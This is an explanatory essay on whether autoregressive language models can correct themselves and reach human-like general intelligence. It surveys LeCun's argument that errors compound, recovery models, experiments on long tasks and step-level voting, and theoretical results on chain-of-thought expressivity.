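# Does self-correcting, human-like general intelligence require abandoning autoregressive language models?

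## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every small piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on networks of this kind. They generate text by choosing a next piece, adding it to the text, and repeating the prediction. This process is called autoregressive because each piece depends on all the pieces before it.

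Several prominent researchers doubt that an autoregressive language model can ever correct itself and learn the way people do. They include Yann LeCun, the best known of them and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) summarizes LeCun's position as the claim that general intelligence requires abandoning autoregressive token prediction, and argues against it. Much of the disagreement depends on what would count as abandoning token prediction, and on what people mean by self-correction and human-like intelligence.

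### Predicting the next token

The small pieces are tokens: words, or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. For a text of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution over sequences, so the formula alone doesn't limit what a model can represent. That depends on the network that computes each factor. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the standard method, in which a model learns the joint distribution of a sequence by learning these next-token probabilities.

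Take the sentence "The kettle is hot" and suppose that each word is one token. A half-trained model might give "The" a probability of 0.05 as an opening, then "kettle" 0.001, "is" 0.2 and "hot" 0.1 (the numbers are invented). Their product is one in a million. Training works with the negative logarithm of each factor, since sums are easier to handle than tiny products:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) \approx 3.0 + 6.9 + 1.6 + 2.3 = 13.8$$

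That sum is the next-token loss, also called cross-entropy. The training program adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. If the probability of "hot" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, its term falls from 2.3 to 0.9. In a practice called teacher forcing, the model always predicts from the true earlier words during training, even where it would have written something else.

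When the model is in use, it has no true text to follow. Someone types "The kettle is", and one run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, might give "hot" a probability of 0.4, "empty" 0.2 and every other token less. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. If it draws "empty", that word conditions everything that follows. The model cannot delete it, though it can go on to write "or rather, hot". Dubois formalizes this as a process in which the state is the text so far, the only available action is to append one token, and the new state is the longer text. The weights stay the same throughout, so only the text differs from one step to the next.

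### How developers build a current model

Most big laboratories publish little about their methods, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete modern pipeline, including the data and running times.

Pretraining comes first and takes the longest. The network is a transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this design's attention mechanism lets the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. The Olmo team trained their model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text, using the next-token loss. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents, which extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once,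 to about 65,000 tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has had little practice at answering requests.

Instruction tuning supplies that practice. Developers continue training with the same loss and change only the text, which now pairs requests with good responses. The Olmo team then added a round of preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other.

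The next stage departs further from text prediction because no existing text serves as the target. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as sums with known answers or code with tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, divides the work between a generator, which has the current model write attempts, and a trainer, which updates the weights to make successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. Writing the attempts takes most of the time and energy. Where the reward depends only on the final result, an attempt in which the model notices and corrects a mistake can score as well as one without mistakes. In late 2025, *INTELLECT-3* (2025) described scaling up RLVR as the dominant way of improving models after pretraining.

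Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, with about 47 days spent on the base model and 9 on everything after it. A later version with more reinforcement learning scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 0.9% for the previous generation's instruction-tuned model of the same size. Better data and long written reasoning also contributed to the gain, so it does not isolate the effect of RLVR. It does show that two models can perform very differently even though both generate text one token at a time.

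The boundaries between stages have also blurred. Olmo's second batch of training text already contained instructions and worked reasoning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining and added records of AI agents performing tasks well before post-training. "Trained to predict human writing" now only loosely describes such a model.

After release, other software surrounds the model and lets it search the web, run code, and keep notes in files to read later. A model used this way is usually called an agent. By mid-2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), developers were judging their flagship models mainly on long tasks of this sort. None of this changes the model's weights, since a remembered name or a retrieved document only adds text to the context window. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI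 Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

### Four things a critic might give up

A language model can use another architecture in place of the transformer and still be autoregressive. State-space models such as Mamba carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back over all of it, and some recent models combine the two designs. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, listed in the references of *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), is one such hybrid. *ZetaGPT* (2026) puts a network with both state-space and attention layers through the usual sequence of pretraining, instruction tuning, human feedback and reinforcement learning, and the result is still an autoregressive language model. Transformers are also used in models that are not language models. V-JEPA 2, a Meta video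 model from LeCun's line of research, runs on one, as Dubois notes.

A language model can abandon left-to-right generation and still use a transformer, learn from the same text as autoregressive models and keep its weights fixed during use. A diffusion language model, for example, begins with a masked or noisy draft and refines it over several rounds, so an early word can still change late in the process.

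LeCun's deeper objection is to text as a system's main source of knowledge. His proposed alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract state, leaving out irrelevant detail, and predicts the next such state. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind until 2026, also wants to replace text as the main source, but with trial and error that uses no human data, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. Neither proposal requires giving up the transformer network.

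Byrnes treats the frozen weights as central. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes argues that a model's real understanding has to be in its weights and that notes in the context window cannot replace it. Someone who accepted only this argument could keep the transformer, the left-to-right writing and the text corpus, and let the model continue learning after release. Byrnes expects whatever eventually replaces language models to differ in other ways too.

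Critics often treat these complaints as one. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thinking Beyond Tokens* that token-level prediction leaves models without persistent memory, grounding in the physical world or goal-directed behaviour, and that neither post-training nor greater scale can supply them. But persistent memory depends on how the weights or stored notes are updated after release, and grounding depends largely on the training data. A system could gain either one and still generate one token at a time.

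Even if language models are not enough on their own, it doesn't follow that they must be abandoned. A critic would also have to show that no addition could make them sufficient. Transformer quotes LeCun as saying "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", which is compatible with keeping a language model as part of a larger system. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) take roughly this position in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*. They propose adding networks for choosing actions, a hierarchical world model (an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including in response to actions) and a memory for particular events, and they allow that the predicting parts could each be a transformer. Even Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include LeCun, grant in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that their goal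 "doesn't dictate a specific architecture", though they prefer JEPA-like prediction to token prediction.

### Three scales of self-correction

At the smallest scale, self-correction means fixing a mistake within an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real responses, of a riddle that asks what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a reasoning stage answers "sugar cube" and then defends this by saying that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A model that first writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and settles on the coffee bean. Both models generate their text from left to right. LeCun's argument that small errors compound as an answer grows longer applies at this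 scale.

People also revise finished work. A programmer who sees a test fail goes back to a function written an hour ago. A model with tools can do much the same, because the failure message enters its context window and it can write the function again. It is harder to know whether the model would have found the fault without a failing test, and its success with one is no evidence either way.

Self-correction can also mean a lasting change in what someone believes or can do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that makes the same mistake on a team's code even after the team has corrected it a hundred times. Each correction may work perfectly within its own session, but none of them changes the model's weights.

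Left-to-right generation matters most for repairs within an answer, while frozen weights matter for lasting change and hardly at all for the riddle. A diffusion model that can revise every word of its draft would still repeat tomorrow a mistake that a user corrected today, if its weights stay fixed and it keeps no record of the correction. An autoregressive model that updated its weights every night might avoid repeating the mistake.

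### What "human-like" adds

General intelligence is best defined here as the ability to learn and do, at human level or above, the full range of mental tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones. The definition includes both learning and doing because a system with an enormous stock of stored skills could pass a test of what it can already do but fail a test of learning. Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions partly by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them.

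Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, excluding physical skills. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and weight each at 10%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though newer models have overtaken both. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored zero on storing new long-term memories, so the thirty-point gain came entirely from the other nine abilities.

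Goldfeder and colleagues object that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the strongest human chess player ever, loses to ordinary software. This seems to be an objection to the word "general" more than to the goal of human-like intelligence, since a definition based on the range of human abilities does not require that range to be universal.

"Human-like" means more than having a broad range of skills. People learn from little experience. Transformer's writer earned a Florida driving licence after 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. People are also fairly reliable at easy tasks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found AI systems "jagged", excelling on difficult tests and failing at some basic tasks. Finally, people learn on the job. Byrnes, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*,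 says that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once, and he expects real general intelligence to do the same.

A system could lack all of this and still be powerful. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, but it changed its field, and Goldfeder and colleagues take it as a model of where AI's value lies. Language models train on far more text than any mathematician could read, but they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and have since moved on to open research problems. The essay *Retiring "AGI"* proposes dropping the single label and distinguishing the automation of economically valuable work, which is under way, from continually learning minds with goals and a sense of self. It predicts that the first will never grow into the second. The distinction can be useful even to someone who doubts that prediction,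 because a model's economic value is poor evidence of how it learns, and inefficient learning doesn't obviously limit what it can do.

### Who holds what

LeCun is betting on world models through a new company, AMI Labs. Silver is betting on learning from experience through another new company, Ineffable Intelligence. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs would keep language models and combine them with symbolic reasoning. Byrnes thinks language models may keep improving at many things but will stay bad at others that matter a great deal. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that next-token prediction alone may fall short on some long-range planning unless developers add a way to track a changing situation. Dubois sees a continuous path from language models to JEPA, with useful intermediate steps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes the age of scaling has given way to a new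 age of research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that learning after deployment may be easier than it looks. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience-minded researcher formerly at DeepMind, raises the possibility that language models that fall short themselves might become good enough at research to invent whatever comes next, but he doubts this will happen soon.

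## Do small errors add up until long answers fail?

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models fits on one slide. Suppose that every token a model writes has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing the model writes later can bring it back. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct only if the model avoids such a token $n$ times in a row:

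$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

At $e$ = 1% and $n$ = 1,000, roughly a page and a half of text, this probability is about 0.004%, or one answer in 23,000. Reducing $e$ to 0.1% raises it to 37%, but it falls to about 0.005% for an answer ten times as long. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

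### Where the argument comes from

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) as the most-cited statement of the argument. But in explaining why scaling is not enough, LeCun's paper gives two other reasons: tokens suit text much better than video, and current models lack the abstract variables they would need to search for a good course of action. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) cites slides that LeCun showed at a debate at New York University in March 2023. His tweets about that debate, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, add that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

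The worry that small errors add up is older than language models. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Ordinary learning theory assumes that a program will meet the same kinds of situation in use as in training, but an imitator's actions affect what it meets next. If a car drifts towards the verge, for example, it enters a situation that the expert driver never demonstrated. Suppose the imitator has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each of 100 steps. If it always recovers at once, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average. If it never recovers, it has about a 10% chance of slipping during the task, and a slip makes it get about 50 steps wrong, so it makes about 5 mistakes on average. In general, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task.

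A language model trained with teacher forcing is in a similar position, because in training it only continues text that someone else wrote. But Ross and Bagnell addressed the problem by changing how their programs were trained. The programs practised over several episodes and moved gradually from the expert's behaviour to their own. They did better at a racing game and at Mario Bros. while still choosing one action at a time.

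### Constant, independent and permanent

Miranda lists the three assumptions the formula needs: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from an error.

The first assumption, that every token carries the same risk, is doubtful for ordinary text. By the chain rule, the probability of avoiding a fatal token is a product of factors $(1-e_t)$, where $e_t$ is the chance of a fatal error at position $t$ given none before it, but the factors need not be equal. Once the writer has chosen a method, most tokens in a worked solution are nearly automatic. If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 real choices that each carry a 1% risk of a fatal error, and the other tokens carry almost none, it succeeds about 82% of the time.

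LeCun has conceded that the second assumption, that errors are independent, is shaky. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a 2024 interview, he calls it "a very strong assumption", and by September 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors". The assumption matters because real errors tend to cluster. For example, a model that gets 10% of tokens wrong on one question in ten, and none wrong on the rest, has an average error rate of 1%, but it answers 90% of questions without a mistake even when the answers are long. Dependence can also do harm if one mistake makes the next more likely.

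The argument depends most on the third assumption. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a small Llama 3 model an opening that named Mark Zuckerberg as the head of Apple. The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead. It didn't always do so, and this was only one prompt, but even a single retraction shows that a false statement doesn't have to ruin the rest of the answer. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* makes the same point about written reasoning. A model can estimate a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can go down as the text gets longer.

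A defender could reply that $e$ should count only the tokens from which the model never recovers. The formula then holds, but $e$ is no longer the model's overall error rate. It could be far smaller, and ordinary accuracy scores don't measure it.

### A model that can recover

Miranda proposes a rival model with two states, on track and off track, and suggests testing which of the two fits real systems better, though he reports no results. The mathematics is short. At each step a model that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and a model that is off track recovers with probability $r$. If $P_n$ is the chance of being on track after $n$ steps, then

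$$P_{n+1} = (1-e)P_n + r(1-P_n) = r + (1-e-r)P_n$$

The chance stops changing when $P = r/(e+r)$. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from that value by $(1-e-r)$, and a model that starts on track begins at a distance of $e/(e+r)$. So

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

When $r = 0$, this reduces to LeCun's formula. With $e$ = 1% and $r$ = 20%, so that a typical detour lasts five steps, the chance of being on track settles near 95% within about 20 steps and stays there however long the answer becomes. That level depends only on the ratio of $r$ to $e$. If the two rates are equal, the model ends up on track half the time.

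| Outcome, with $e$ = 1% | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never made an error | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| On track at the end, $r$ = 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| On track at the end, $r$ = 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| On track at the end, $r$ = 20%, but 1 error in 100 is permanent | 94% | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows describe the same model. Over 1,000 steps it goes wrong between nine and ten times on average, so it almost never produces a flawless transcript, but it is on track at the end 95% of the time. Which row matters depends on the task. Corrected mistakes don't matter to someone who only wants the answer to a sum, but every line of a pharmacist's dispensing log has to be right.

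### A different token is not always a wrong one

One version of the argument doesn't depend on factual mistakes. *Contra LeCun* quotes and answers a commenter, Razied, who points out that a model's probabilities always differ slightly from those of human writers, so the typical text it produces becomes exponentially less probable, as human text, the longer it runs. On this view, the model drifts further from its training data as it writes and has to generalise a long way to stay coherent.

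The mathematics is right, but it applies to harmless differences too. Suppose people write "couch" 60% of the time and "sofa" 40%, and a model does the reverse. After 100 such choices, the model's typical text is about 3,300 times less probable than typical human text by human word frequencies, yet it contains no mistakes. *Contra LeCun* argues along these lines that the model doesn't need to reproduce a particular person's long sequence of words. Each next step only has to make sense given the steps before it. Drift of this kind is a problem only if it also makes the next step worse, which experiments can measure.

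### What happens on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues devised a task with easy steps that require no planning or recall from training, so that only its length could make it hard. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

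They ran seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, 100 times each and without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect at the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. The models were also close to perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

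To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones of which a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes did not automatically count against later answers. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that long text is difficult in itself. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, largely overcame this difficulty. But even these models made more errors of their own as the share of errors in the history rose.

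Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training a model to produce the most likely continuation. After a page of bad sums, another bad sum is a likely continuation. The effect cannot explain a model's first mistake, but it raises $e$ afterwards, just as the model needs to recover. This is close to the problem LeCun's critics have to worry about, because the model's own output leads it into more mistakes.

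The effect did not appear in every autoregressive model. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the correct result instead of a plausible continuation. Or they may not have used their earlier answers, since the software removed earlier reasoning from the transcript and the new reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which is weak evidence for the first explanation. Showing them only their most recent turns helped a lot, which is evidence for the second. If the second is the main reason, the reasoning models were avoiding the influence of earlier mistakes more than correcting them. That works for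 a running total, where the last few turns contain everything the model needs, but it would not help with revising a long proof.

Written reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tested managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, passed 100, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the constant-error formula, 80% success over 2,176 additions implies about one error per 10,000 additions. These models are from 2025, so the figures are best read as a lower bound.

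The task is artificial, and it gives no credit for correcting an earlier total. The researchers also looked for the same pattern in more realistic work by reading annotated records of failed agents. They judged that repeated or self-reinforcing mistakes played a part in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household chores. They made these judgements by hand, and the records contain only failures, so the percentages don't measure how often agents recovered.

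Sinha and colleagues also turn LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the length at which its success rate falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, the formula allows 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Every tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task ten times longer. Razied describes this relation as a weakness, since halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length. But if the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace, the feasible length grows exponentially. So even if all three of its assumptions held, the formula would only show how reliable autoregressive models must be for a task of a given length, and would put no fixed limit on what they can do.

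### Voting on every step

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by repeating the work. Suppose a model attempts each step three times, independently, and the software keeps the majority answer. With a 1% error rate, the vote fails only if at least two attempts are wrong:

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

A thousand such steps all succeed about 74% of the time, compared with 0.004% when each step gets one attempt. Five attempts per step raise the chance that all thousand succeed to about 99%.

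All of this depends on the attempts failing independently. If they always fail together, three votes are no better than one. Even occasional shared failures are a serious problem. Suppose one step in 1,000 is confusing enough to defeat every attempt, and the other errors are independent and bring the total error rate to 1%. Three votes then complete 1,000 steps about 29% of the time, and adding more votes can't raise that above 37%.

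In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models could usually solve it with five or six disks, but that their success rate fell sharply with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, all of which had to be right.

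Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage. The call saw the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software kept sampling until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and faces a single rival, it wins with probability

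$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of around one in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion per move. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

The two groups got different results from voting, most likely because their set-ups differed. Sinha and colleagues tried a majority vote with a 12-billion-weight Gemma model on their running total and saw only a marginal gain. Their votes all came from the same long transcript, which contained the same earlier mistakes. In one version, the model also rarely did a turn correctly, which voting can't fix. MAKER discarded the transcript after every move, so a confused answer could affect later moves only if it won the vote.

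Even then, errors were not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, two runs never failed on the same move. But over the whole puzzle, when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than chance would predict. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model had got stuck in a loop. Discarding both the long and the badly formatted answers removed many of the shared errors, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

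In the interview with Fridman, LeCun calls methods of this sort, which generate many candidates and pick the best, "horribly inefficient". For small steps, the extra computation is modest. With a 1% error rate per step and a target of 95% overall success, the winning answer at each step needs a lead of three votes in a task of a thousand steps, four in a task of a million and six in a task of a billion. LeCun is right about large steps. If each attempt had to cover 1,000 steps at once, only one in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the computation spent on the others would be wasted. Meyerson and colleagues could use small steps because they supplied both the strategy and the division into moves. They leave open how a system might find a good division for itself, which it would have to do when developing a new theory, because nobody could list the steps in advance.

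### What is left of the argument

MAKER is a counterexample to the claim that a process built from autoregressive models must break down as it grows longer. It is a weak example of self-correction, though, because no single call detected its own mistake.

A narrower version of the argument holds for permanent errors, which either can't be undone (an agent has deleted the only copy of a file) or are never revealed by later work. In the last row of the table, only one error in 100 is permanent, yet success still falls from 94% at 100 steps to 37% at 10,000. If a system makes permanent errors at a steady rate, its chance of success again declines exponentially, though much more slowly. This would be just as true of a system with another design. Sawtell-Rickson notes that a world model, which LeCun would use instead of token prediction, also makes imperfect predictions and drifts when it predicts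 many steps in a row.

LeCun's better argument is about where a model's ability to recover comes from. When Fridman suggested that training data might exert a "gravitational pull towards the truth", LeCun answered that developers can train a model to behave well on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied for any training set to cover. In the two-state model, this means $r$ may be high for familiar mistakes and close to zero for unfamiliar ones. Razied adds that a model trained purely by imitation would need a great many examples of its own kinds of mistake, each followed by a good correction, and doubts that anyone could collect enough of them. *Contra LeCun* answers that language can express any thought, including thoughts about language itself, so the patterns of human thinking may be present in the text. A model that learned those patterns might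 need relatively little writing to imitate, though the post admits that this is speculative. The two sides disagree about how much a model can learn about recovering from mistakes by predicting text that people wrote, and neither side's argument depends on the order in which the model produces tokens.

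## What next-token training can and cannot teach

Whether a language model can learn to recover from mistakes depends partly on what its network could compute with ideal weights, and partly on which weights training produces. A model allowed to write out its work could, in principle, compute anything an ordinary computer can. The weights that training will produce are much less certain, and they depend heavily on the training text.

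### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gathers information from other positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the result at every position. A layer processes all positions at the same time, so it can do a lot of computation, but it adds only one step to a sequence in which each step depends on the last. A network with 80 layers performs roughly 80 of these steps per forward pass, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

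Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. A small circuit can reproduce the arithmetic of each layer. Since the number of layers is fixed, joining these circuits gives one whose depth (the longest path from an input to the output) doesn't grow with the length of the text. If the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of that length, the circuit needs only AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Such circuits can solve a class of problems called TC⁰, and a transformer that answers at once can't solve any problem outside that class.

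Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a long series of swaps and asks where each cup ended up. Following one swap is trivial. But Li, Liu and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that most theorists believe no fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can follow a series of any length. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that TC⁰, the class of problems such circuits can solve, contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

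The limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would cover 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. If the conjecture is right, every fixed network fails beyond some length, but that length could be large for a model with dozens of layers.

### What written reasoning adds

Each token a model writes enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a chain of a thousand passes instead of one. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap. Each pass then has to apply only one swap to the latest order.

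Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured how much this helps. Let $t(n)$ be the number of tokens a transformer may write before answering a question of length $n$, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve with that many. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

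Here $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about $t$ steps. The tilde means that we ignore logarithmic factors. So whatever a Turing machine can do in $t$ steps, some transformer can do by writing about $t$ tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
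| About $\log n$ | Little more, and no known practical problem benefits |
| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the cups |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The proof shows that a language model can in principle revise anything it has written, contrary to the complaint that it can't take anything back. A Turing machine constantly overwrites the data on its tape, whereas a transformer can only append. In the construction, each token the transformer writes records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what it wrote then. Old entries stay in the text, but later ones supersede them.

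Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem assumes an idealised attention that averages equally over the best-matching positions, a slightly altered normalisation step, and precision that grows with the length of the text. They add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. Some of the idealisation is unnecessary. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited written reasoning.

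### From possible to learnable

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently, given a suitable dataset that spells out the intermediate steps. Such a predictor scores each candidate token by a weighted sum over the context. In an experiment, a simple network with 775 million weights and no attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right, compared with a published 5.3% for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task.

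Malach's proof allowed different weights at each position in the answer, whereas real language models reuse the same weights throughout. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) later proved, in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, that a single artificial neuron with the same weights at every position is enough. The neuron multiplies the values in its context by those weights, adds the products and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. It then appends that output to the context and repeats.

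To simulate a circuit, the neuron produces the value of each gate at a scheduled step. Each weight applies to a fixed distance back in the sequence, so two wires that span the same distance would have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by scheduling the gates so that the gap between every pair is different. Times 1, 2, 5 and 7, for example, have gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so every wire gets its own weight. After a fixed re-encoding of the input, a circuit of $s$ gates takes on the order of $s^2$ steps, regardless of its depth. Because circuits of moderate size can reproduce any polynomial-time computation, the neuron can too.

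They also show that a function a neuron can compute may still be hard to learn unless the training data includes the intermediate steps. If the data contains the neuron's complete trajectory, a standard algorithm can find suitable weights efficiently. In one experiment, they recorded the internal activity of an image classifier on 4,000 pictures, and a neuron trained on those records agreed with the classifier on 99.5% of test images. But if the data contains only questions and final answers, no efficient algorithm can learn all such neurons, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which modern cryptography relies on).

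Malach points out that if some program could achieve general intelligence, then a next-token predictor could in theory learn it from the right data. The right data would be a step-by-step record of such a program running, which nobody has. Human writing leaves out most of the steps in human reasoning, and the theorems don't establish whether the steps that remain are enough. The hardness result doesn't show that they are too few, because it covers the worst case, and a particular useful skill may be far easier to learn.

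### A choice that training barely teaches

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a small task to show how teacher forcing can go wrong. It uses a star-shaped graph, in which several chains of numbered points, or arms, lead away from a common start. The model receives the edges in random order, along with the start and a goal at the tip of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. For example, if the start is 8 and the goal is 3, the correct path could be 8, 41, 17, 60, 3.

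Only the choice of 41 is difficult. Once on an arm, the model can find each next point by looking up a single edge. Working back from the goal makes even the first choice easy, because only one edge leads into each point.

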